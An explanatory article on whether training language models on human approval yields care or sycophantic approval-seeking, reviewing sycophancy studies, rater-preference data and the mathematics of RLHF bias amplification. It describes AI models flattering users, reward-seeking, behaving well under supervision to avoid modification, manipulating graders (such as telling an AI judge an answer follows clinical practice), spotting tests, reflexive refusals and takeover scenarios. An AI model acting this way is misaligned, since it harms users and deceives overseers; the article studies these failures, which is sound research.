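# Does Training AI on Human Approval Sustain Care for People or Replace It with Approval-Seeking?

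## What would it mean for an AI to care about people rather than seek their approval?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write by predicting how a text continues, one fragment of a word at a time. Developers train them in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text, much of it written by people. Then it answers questions and requests, people or other AI systems rate the answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Human writing is full of concern for others, among other feelings, so a model that can produce it has learned a good deal about what concern sounds like and what it leads people to do. Researchers disagree about how the second stage affects what the model learned in the first. Rewarding kind and useful answers may strengthen the dispositions behind them. It may also teach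 the model to be liked, which is different from being kind and useful and sometimes conflicts with it.

### From predicting text to earning reward

The first stage, pre-training, uses an enormous amount of data. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the text alone came to more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI also trained it on material generated by its earlier models, including GPT-5.6. Those models had already been through reward training, so a new model may pick up some of an older assistant's manner before its own reward training begins.

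The product of this stage, called a base model, has no settled attitude to people. Predicting a story or a forum thread requires some grasp of what the people in it want, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the base model to an author who has to understand every character. In one story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a man secretly wants the job his former colleague is applying for, and he gives her a lukewarm reference when she asks for one. The same model could have written a loyal friend. Which character appears depends on the text so far. In 2021, Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant out of a base model without using any reward, by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant ahead of the user's request.

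OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training steps. The company first trains a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers call the model at this stage a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The training directly changes only those probabilities. The reward applies to the response and carries no information about why the model produced it.

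For ordinary conversation, the reward comes from users, paid raters and AI judges. Users mostly supply it by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI added these clicks as a reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Paid raters compare responses and pick the better one. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, so that it can score far more responses than people could read. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An AI judge is a model that grades another model's responses, often against written principles. Developers combine these sources. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trained Claude Opus 4.6 on both human and AI feedback. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the aim of post-training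 as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

Code and mathematics are easier to reward than conversation, because a program can often check whether an answer is right, but no existing program can check whether a conversation left a person better off.

### A patient who wants encouragement

Suppose a woman has taken an antidepressant for eight months and feels better than she has in years. She tells an AI assistant that she is tired of being someone who needs pills and is stopping today, and she asks for encouragement.

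One answer would be, "That's wonderful, and it takes real strength. Nobody knows your body better than you do. Trust that feeling. You've got this!"

The AI could also reply, "I'm glad you feel well, and it makes sense to want to be off the tablets. But I'd urge you not to stop all at once. You may feel well because the medicine is working, and stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, bad sleep and low mood within days. Whoever prescribed it can tell you whether this is a good time and plan a gradual reduction. Shall we write down what to ask?"

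The second answer helps her by giving her what she needs to decide well, though it disappoints her slightly where the first would please her. It neither refuses to help nor overrules her. She may be right to come off the drug, and the decision remains hers.

The reward for this exchange could come from the woman, a paid rater or an AI judge, but each would grade an answer without knowing what happens to her afterwards. The woman knows her own history best, but she reads the answer in the mood in which she asked for it and rates it within a minute or so, if at all. If she relapses two months later, her thumbs-up doesn't change. A paid rater has no stake in hearing encouragement and probably has guidelines to follow, so is more likely than she is to prefer the second answer. But the rater may have no medical training and only a few minutes, and has to rely partly on how careful and warm an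 answer sounds. An AI judge can very likely draw on more pharmacology than the rater and can check the answer against a principle such as "consider the user's long-term wellbeing", but it too has only the text to go on.

The model could also answer, "I can't give medical advice. Please consult a healthcare professional before making any change to your medication." The woman would dislike this and might well stop her tablets anyway, but a rater working from a safety checklist might score it highly, and so might an AI judge with a crudely worded principle. A model can seek approval through caution as easily as through flattery, depending on whose approval counts.

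### Care, approval-seeking and habit

Care here means a stable disposition to act for a person's welfare, even when doing so loses approval or nobody is watching. Approval-seeking is a disposition to seek a good judgment from a user, a rater or an AI judge, whether or not the person benefits. Both definitions describe what a model does across many situations, and neither implies that it feels anything. A model with an inner life might still be an approval-seeker.

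A model's conduct is also better evidence of whether it cares than its description of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe if developers build it with present methods, make this point in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When asked in the abstract, language models readily agree that it is wrong to feed a vulnerable person's delusions, yet some have done so over hours of conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a model may simply lose track of what it knows in a long conversation. Even so, an assistant's assurance that it cares is weak evidence, because its training rewarded it for talking that way.

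In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define a concept close to approval-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. The grader is whatever process scores the model, and they distinguish what it rewards from what users and developers want. Approval-seeking is broader, since it includes a model that simply wants the woman with the antidepressant to be pleased with it. Like reward-seeking in their sense, approval-seeking can be an end in itself or a means, as when a model behaves well under supervision so that nobody modifies it. Which of the two it is would matter a great deal once supervision stopped.

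A model might also have neither motive. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can reliably do what earns reward without representing reward at all. Perhaps it warns the patient only because, in training, answers that mentioned a doctor scored well when the message mentioned stopping a medicine. Such a habit would not depend on any view of her welfare or of the grader. If she writes instead that she has "flushed the little white things and feels free", the warning may not come because the familiar words are missing, whereas a model that was keeping track of her welfare would still recognize the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest stranger possibilities, such as a chatbot that pursues a particular upbeat cadence in users' replies, which usually accompanies satisfaction but is not the same thing.

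Real models are probably mixtures. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of input and not others, and suggest that one model could rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason openly about graders in long technical tasks. The training records of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, are consistent with this. Anthropic found that in coding environments it remarked more often that it was being graded than it did in environments meant to shape its values, though a model can notice a grader without trying to please it. The line between habit and motive may also be blurred. If shard theory is right, reward builds up many small influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts, and the line could hardly be sharp.

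### Where the motives come apart

On most requests, a model that cares about people and one that seeks their approval behave the same way. If someone wants a recipe converted to grams, the same answer helps and pleases them, and a model would give it whether it acted from care, approval-seeking or habit. Højmark and colleagues argue more generally that a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. More examples of ordinary requests therefore can't distinguish these models, but three kinds of situation can.

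In a conflict case, the answer that pleases the judge differs from the answer that helps, so whether a case is one depends on who the judge is. The antidepressant request is a conflict case if the user grades the answer, but it may not be if a well-informed rater does, because that rater would score the helpful answer higher. Helping the patient under such a rater is therefore weaker evidence of care than it seems, since a model seeking the rater's approval could give the same answer.

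Cases where no one is watching help distinguish care from approval-seeking. Suppose the model is working as an agent that sorts the woman's correspondence, with no one reading its output line by line, and it finds a pharmacy notice that two of her drugs interact. If it cares about her, it has a reason to flag the notice even though doing so will win no approval. If it only seeks approval and is sure nobody will ever check, it has no such reason. But a model acting from habit would behave the same whether or not anyone was looking, so good behavior when unobserved is some evidence against approval-seeking and hardly any against habit. Ruling out habit requires unfamiliar circumstances, like the message about the little white things.

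The remaining kind of case is one where the model can influence its grader. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could, over months, lead the woman to expect praise and resent caution, which would raise its ratings. It could also add a line to its answer telling the AI judge that the response follows clinical best practice. Højmark and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a reward-seeker tries to seize control of the reward process itself. A caring model has no reason to do any of this, because a better score obtained that way doesn't help the patient. If anything, it has reason to keep the judge well informed.

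All of these situations depend on what the model believes. An unobserved case separates the motives only if the model believes no one is watching, and capable models often suspect that they are being tested. In one hand-picked transcript that Højmark and colleagues print, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treats a staged conflict between the grader's wishes and the users' as a test. It sides with the users for that reason, although its choice looks like loyalty to them.

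### The hope for lasting kindness

The distinction also matters if AI development goes badly wrong. Some people hope that systems which began by imitating human writing will keep a little human kindness even if their other goals turn out badly. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* explains that a little might matter a lot, because keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that an AI in control of the world could eventually reach. The post roughly estimates an 85 per cent chance that such an AI would have at least some small motivation to do so. That figure includes deals with outside parties who want humans to survive as well as any concern of the AI's own, and the post still expects about half of all people to die. Yudkowsky and Soares think the hope is mistaken. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that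 an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent nice, and that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. An AI might, for instance, grant every human wish with no safeguards, repeating the mistake of the cheerful answer to the antidepressant request on a global scale. Any kindness learned from human text would also have to survive a long course of reinforcement learning, in which some of the reward may go to answers like "You've got this!"

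## Do people approve of answers that are bad for them?

Approval misleads training only when people prefer an answer that serves them worse, so it matters how often this happens and how much worse the preferred answer is. Most of the research is about sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when doing so goes against the facts or the user's interest. Experimenters can produce sycophantic answers on demand and ask people whether they enjoyed them, but it is harder to show that the answers harmed people.

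### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral that anyone can download. The researchers gave the models 3,027 general requests for advice and counted how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or was planning to do. Human replies did so 39 per cent of the time, while the models did so about 87 per cent of the time on average. Both rates exclude replies that took no clear side, and the median model's rate is based on only 885 replies.

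A second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had decided against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The Decoder reproduces one exchange about a visitor who found no bins in a park and hung a bag of rubbish on a tree. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o's reply called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. A third set contained 6,560 statements describing deceit, lawbreaking and other harmful acts, and the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of cases.

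The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", must be in percentage points, because the paper's chart gives differences from the human baseline of 39 per cent. Misread as a ratio, it would put the models at about 58 per cent on the general questions. Stanford's news report (2026) applies the 49 to the general questions and the Reddit posts together, which fits gaps of 48 and 51 points. A ratio could not cover the Reddit posts, because the human rate there is zero by construction.

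These counts show that models often side with users when other people would not, but not that users like it. To test that, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that did one or the other.

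After the live chat, people whose chatbot had backed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot had not. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, take the first step or change their own behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, up to two points in how right people felt and nearly one and a half in their willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, three quarters of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read support.

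Even so, participants rated the quality of the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher, reported 6 to 9 per cent more trust in the model, and rated their own likelihood of returning with a similar question 13 per cent higher. They often described the supportive chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Many of them therefore can't have been knowingly choosing comfort over good advice. People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who believed a person had, but it swayed them just as much.

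### How much harm?

It is clearer that participants liked the supportive replies than that the replies were bad for them. A crowd had already judged the characters in the imagined disputes to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the 800 real conflicts, and some of those participants were presumably right not to apologise. When they were wrong, part of the harm fell on the other person. The experiments also compared only approving and disapproving replies, because participants tended to read replies meant to be neutral as mildly supportive. Some of the gap in results may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite.

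*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed whatever the user thought with a neutral one, whose replies had been stripped of validating language by a second model. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest caution about how much damage one flattering conversation does.

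Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters in which validation could do real harm, because they were considering or had already done something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one left people slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. It had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, time spent with others or emotional wellbeing.

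Findings on self-image are mixed. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* covers experiments on short political discussions with chatbots. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such inflation, relative to the neutral chatbot, over three weeks of personal advice.

So the measured harms to the typical participant are mostly small. This is to be expected, because experiments leave out the cases where bad advice does the most damage. No ethics board would let researchers encourage a volunteer to stop taking a medicine, for example.

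### Liking, learning and feeling understood

People can at least partly tell that the chatbot they enjoy is not the one that teaches them most. In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), Jason Lee (2026) describes an experiment on this that Braden Hall and William Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default settings.

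People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts more fully. The default model was close to the affirming one on appeal, enjoyment and mental effort. Lee reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and notes that the experiment measured engagement with the problem, not whether people made better decisions afterwards.

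The result depends on what users are asked. Asking whether they enjoyed a conversation would have favoured agreement, while asking whether they learned anything would have favoured challenge. People can press a thumbs-up button for either reason, so a thumbs-up doesn't show which one they had in mind. Asking whether a conversation was "helpful" doesn't solve the problem, because in the three-week study people found the affirming chatbot more helpful than the challenging one.

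When people can compare styles directly, many prefer agreement, but many others do not. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, in random order, and then asked which they would most want to continue with. The affirming chatbot received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot tended to cite its objectivity.

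The other 45 per cent preferred something else, and not everyone in the majority was choosing badly. Someone who has had a dreadful day may want company more than correction, and feeling understood is valuable in itself. Participants in the three-week study felt better after talking to the affirming chatbot than after talking to either of the others. A supportive answer is also accurate when the user's view is correct or their plan is sensible, so a chatbot instructed to agree with everything will sometimes be right to agree.

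### What raters choose

Most of the people above were judging advice about their own lives. Paid raters usually have less at stake, and researchers can examine their choices directly, because some of the comparisons used to train models are public. The best-known early analysis is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, who took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's collection of helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. The researchers then fitted a model of the form

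P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight for that feature, estimated from raters' choices, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If every weight were zero, raters would be equally likely to choose either response.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters chose. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that raters would choose a response by more than about six percentage points, so their preference for agreement was modest.

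The same researchers then compared truthful replies with replies that agreed with a user's mistake. They collected 266 popular misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one and asked for comment. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, selected from 4,096 attempts. The reward model for Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply to the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The explained correction usually beat the agreeing reply, but lost 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

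This is good news for answers that give their reasons, like the careful one about the antidepressant. But the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they lost nothing by accepting the correction. They also had no internet access, so when they chose the flattering answer, it may have been because they believed it. Better-informed raters would fix this second problem, but they wouldn't change how a user who dislikes being corrected reacts.

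A preference for agreement is also not a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated valid user claims from invalid ones. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid, then rated the response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. For three public datasets, the researchers calculated how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The table gives that difference in percentage points.

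| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall lean is weak, and the most common result in all three datasets was a tie. In the first and third datasets, the lean was stronger when the user had the facts right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because people generally like agreement.

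The exception is Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask two models a question and vote for the better answer. There, the lean was 23.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. The lean also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while among Anthropic's crowdworkers it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The datasets differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so who judged the answers may not explain the whole contrast. But we would expect this contrast if people find it harder to reward correction when they are the ones being corrected.

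Flattering material can also come from the example answers used before reward training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared these answers with preference data by measuring how strongly each matched a pattern of internal model activity associated with sycophancy. The preference data scored higher for only one of the models tested, OLMo 3. These findings do not establish how sycophantic a trained model becomes, since training can amplify a small preference for flattery in the ratings.

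### Approval before and after the outcome

All these ratings measure immediate approval, which people give just after reading an answer. Considered approval is how the same person would judge the answer after learning what it led to and having time to think about it. Training nearly always uses immediate approval, such as a thumbs-up from the woman with the antidepressant.

The gap between what people approve of and what is good for them could be large, because a confident answer makes people worse at noticing what they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could always decline to answer, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI hardly ever declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly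 twice as confident. When participants earned money for correct answers and lost money for errors, they sought and followed the advice less and answered more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. People rating a chatbot's answers face no such penalty, so they have little reason to be as careful as the participants who had money at stake.

Experience alone doesn't seem to produce considered approval. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the affirming chatbot as more helpful than the alternatives and felt increasingly understood by it. They had no way of knowing how the other chatbots would have advised them. People would also be unlikely to notice a drop of a fifth of a point in their satisfaction with friends and family, let alone trace it to a chatbot.

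Larger consequences are easier to notice. In a South Korean government survey that Lee cites, 17.8 per cent of the 449 people who had used AI for mental health or counselling said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. Nobody appears to have asked such people to rate the advice again, and none of the experiments here reports a second rating after people knew how the advice had turned out, so how often they would change their minds is unknown.

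Judging answers in hindsight would introduce other errors. A patient who stops her tablets overnight and feels fine may praise the answer that encouraged her. Another may taper carefully, as advised, and blame the advice when she relapses. Bad advice can also affect how a person later judges it. The participants whom a chatbot had supported in a quarrel became more certain that they were right. If one of them never apologises and the friendship ends, she may take that as proof that the chatbot was right about her friend.

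## How does preference training turn a small bias into sycophancy?

Raters lean towards agreement only slightly, and in some datasets mainly when the user is right. A model that copied their preferences exactly would be only slightly sycophantic. But reward training can exaggerate a preference, and in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when it does so and by how much. They follow the bias as raters' comparisons become a reward and the reward then changes how often the model gives each answer.

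### From comparisons to a reward

A rater who compares two answers picks a winner, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. Developers usually bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt has a hidden score r(y), and that only the difference between two scores affects how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

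P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either. If one scores 0.5 higher, raters choose it 62 per cent of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, they choose it 88 per cent of the time. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change these probabilities, so the scores have no absolute meaning. The differences between them reflect how reliably raters chose one answer over another.

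If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 62 per cent of the time, an accurate reward model will score agreement 0.5 higher. That difference reflects the raters' preference, not an error in the model.

### From a reward to a new policy

Developers want the model to earn more reward without drifting too far from what it was. Shapira and colleagues write this as choosing a new policy q to maximise

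average reward under q − (1/β) × KL(q‖p)

Here p is the base policy, meaning the model as it stood before this stage. (It has usually already learned from example answers, so it is not a raw base model.) The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p. A large β makes movement cheap, so β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. The best possible q has a simple form:

q(y) = p(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

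Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, with Z rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one. An answer with zero probability under the base policy therefore still has zero probability, though whether real training adds anything new is a separate question.

Suppose the woman with the antidepressant says that stopping at once must be safe because she feels well. Thirty per cent of the base policy's answers agree with her and the rest correct her. Every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by e^0.5, or 1.65, which raises the share of agreeing answers to 41 per cent. At β = 4, the multiplier is e^2, or 7.4, and the share rises to 76 per cent.

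The 1.65 is also the raters' odds of choosing agreement, 62 to 38. Training at β = 1 multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds once. Training at β = 4 has the same effect as four such rounds, which is how a mild preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the model. The table shows variations on this example. A 56 per cent preference is six points above chance, about the largest effect of any single feature in the comparisons Sharma and colleagues analysed.

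| Agreeing answers before training | Raters choose agreement | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% of the time | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| 30% | 56% of the time | 35% | 41% | 53% |
| 1% | 62% of the time | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

None of these values of β is an estimate for a real system. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

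Real answers don't come in two blocks with one score each, and the general result covers any spread of scores. Let g(y) be any measurable property of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the base policy's answers. In words, training makes a property more common exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, those with the property tend to carry larger weights. For a yes-or-no property this becomes

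change in share = s(1 − s)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

where s is the share of agreeing answers before training, M₁ is their average weight and M₀ is the average weight of the correcting answers. In the example at β = 1, with corrections scored at zero, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 / 1.19, or the eleven points by which agreement rose. The factor s(1 − s) explains the last row of the table. A model that almost always corrects her gives the training little agreement to amplify.

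When β is small, only average scores matter, so agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average. When β is large, a few answers with extreme scores can outweigh all the others and reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 per cent of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1 per cent score 3. Starting from 30 per cent, agreement rises to 49 per cent at β = 1 but falls below 10 per cent at β = 3, because the rare excellent corrections outweigh the other answers. Rare and very charming flattery could similarly increase agreement even if corrections scored higher on average.

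A reward model can also shape answers without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. The change in g is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking of answers matters, so even a tiny lead in reward can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the system returns an agreeing answer whenever it draws at least one. When 30 per cent of the base policy's answers agree and N = 4, that happens 76 per cent of the time.

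### When raters' choices tilt the reward

Shapira and colleagues test whether a set of preferences will produce a reward that favours agreement by looking at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt. For each pair, they take the probability P that a rater prefers the agreeing answer and compute its log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). The average over all mixed pairs is what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, this statistic equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting, so its sign shows whether light training pushes the model toward agreeing or correcting.

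This statistic can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers are warm and mild, and beat corrections 60 per cent of the time. The remaining tenth tell the woman to throw out every medicine in the house, and win 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the log-odds are +0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the reckless ones, so the weighted average is −0.09. Log-odds have no lower limit, so a few answers that almost always lose can outweigh many that win slightly more often than they lose. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any majority in favour of agreement short of unanimity.

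This is only limited reassurance, because the average determines the outcome only when training is very light. In the same example, with agreement again starting at 30 per cent and all corrections scoring alike, agreement's share falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, is back above 30 per cent by β = 0.1, and reaches 37 per cent at β = 1. It rises because training soon removes the reckless agreeing answers and keeps promoting the warm ones.

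Preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model, for example when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The fitted reward can then favour correction even though the statistic is positive. The statistic remains reliable only if it is large compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs.

Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder, even when they don't share the belief, or because they share the belief and choose the answer that matches it. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as happens with a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent raters' verdicts, but they don't test this. Chatbot Arena's visitors rated replies to their own messages and strongly favoured agreement with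 mistaken moral and personal claims, which fits the conjecture. Anthropic's crowdworkers also rated replies to their own messages and favoured such agreement only slightly, but they were playing a part and may not have held the beliefs they typed.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions with added pressure from the user. In one version, the user asks a question, such as whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In the other, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, the researchers told a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's stance and 64 that were accurate and corrected the user. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all 128.

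The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, and the theory predicts that optimising the reward on those prompts should make the model less sycophantic.

To check this, the researchers divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. This result is partly built into the method, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. Still, it shows that a tilt measured on staged answers carries over to answers that a model gives unprompted. That second model was also more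 sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, as one would expect if the prompts that favoured agreement outweighed the others, but the comparison doesn't isolate the tilt as the cause.

The 30 to 40 per cent figure also needs some caution. Answers written to support the user may also sound more encouraging or less hesitant, and the researchers didn't control for sentiment or length. Not every prompt contains a false belief, either. One of the listed templates has the user suggest the correct answer, and one printed example asks for the assistant's favourite colour.

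Better reward models reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top one on a standard ranking. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The top-ranked model did so in 31 per cent.

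### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement by a known amount, developers can subtract that amount. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary trained one, as measured by KL divergence, without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the base policy did. The answer is to train on a corrected reward,

r(y) − λA(y)

where A(y) is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−βλ). For the share of agreement to stay where it was, the average weights of the two groups must be equal, so e^(−βλ)M₁ = M₀. Solving for λ gives

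λ = (1/β) ln(M₁/M₀)

or zero if M₁ is no larger than M₀, in which case nothing needs correcting. In the antidepressant example λ is 0.5, exactly the unearned bonus, and agreement stays at 30 per cent however hard the training pushes. The penalty treats all agreeing answers alike, so training still favours the clearer and better-written answers within each group. It also leaves the original 30 per cent in place.

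Shapira and colleagues derive this penalty but don't test it. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) had already tried a similar one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, on about 400 examples to score each answer for sycophancy, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. A language model then commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and best-of-N selection picked among up to 32 comments. Increasing N made the comments follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward, from a model called UltraRM, but less closely under the penalised reward.

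Best-of-N selection with a second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. But a language model trained by reinforcement learning against the original Starling-RM reward became slightly more sycophantic, so best-of-N selection may not predict even whether full training will raise or lower sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman did not run reinforcement learning against the penalised reward, so it is unknown whether the penalty would still reduce sycophancy under full training.

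Penalizing detected sycophancy might not prevent it, because a model under training can find agreeing answers that the detector misses. Agreement is often implicit, as when an answer endorses a belief by not questioning it. The penalty must also not apply to agreement with users who are right. When Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe only on matters of opinion, it treated all agreement as sycophancy, so they added examples in which agreeing with a correct user counted as acceptable. Fein and colleagues tried removing the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing helpful agreement or causing some other problem.

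### What the theory leaves out

The theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also treat each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others.

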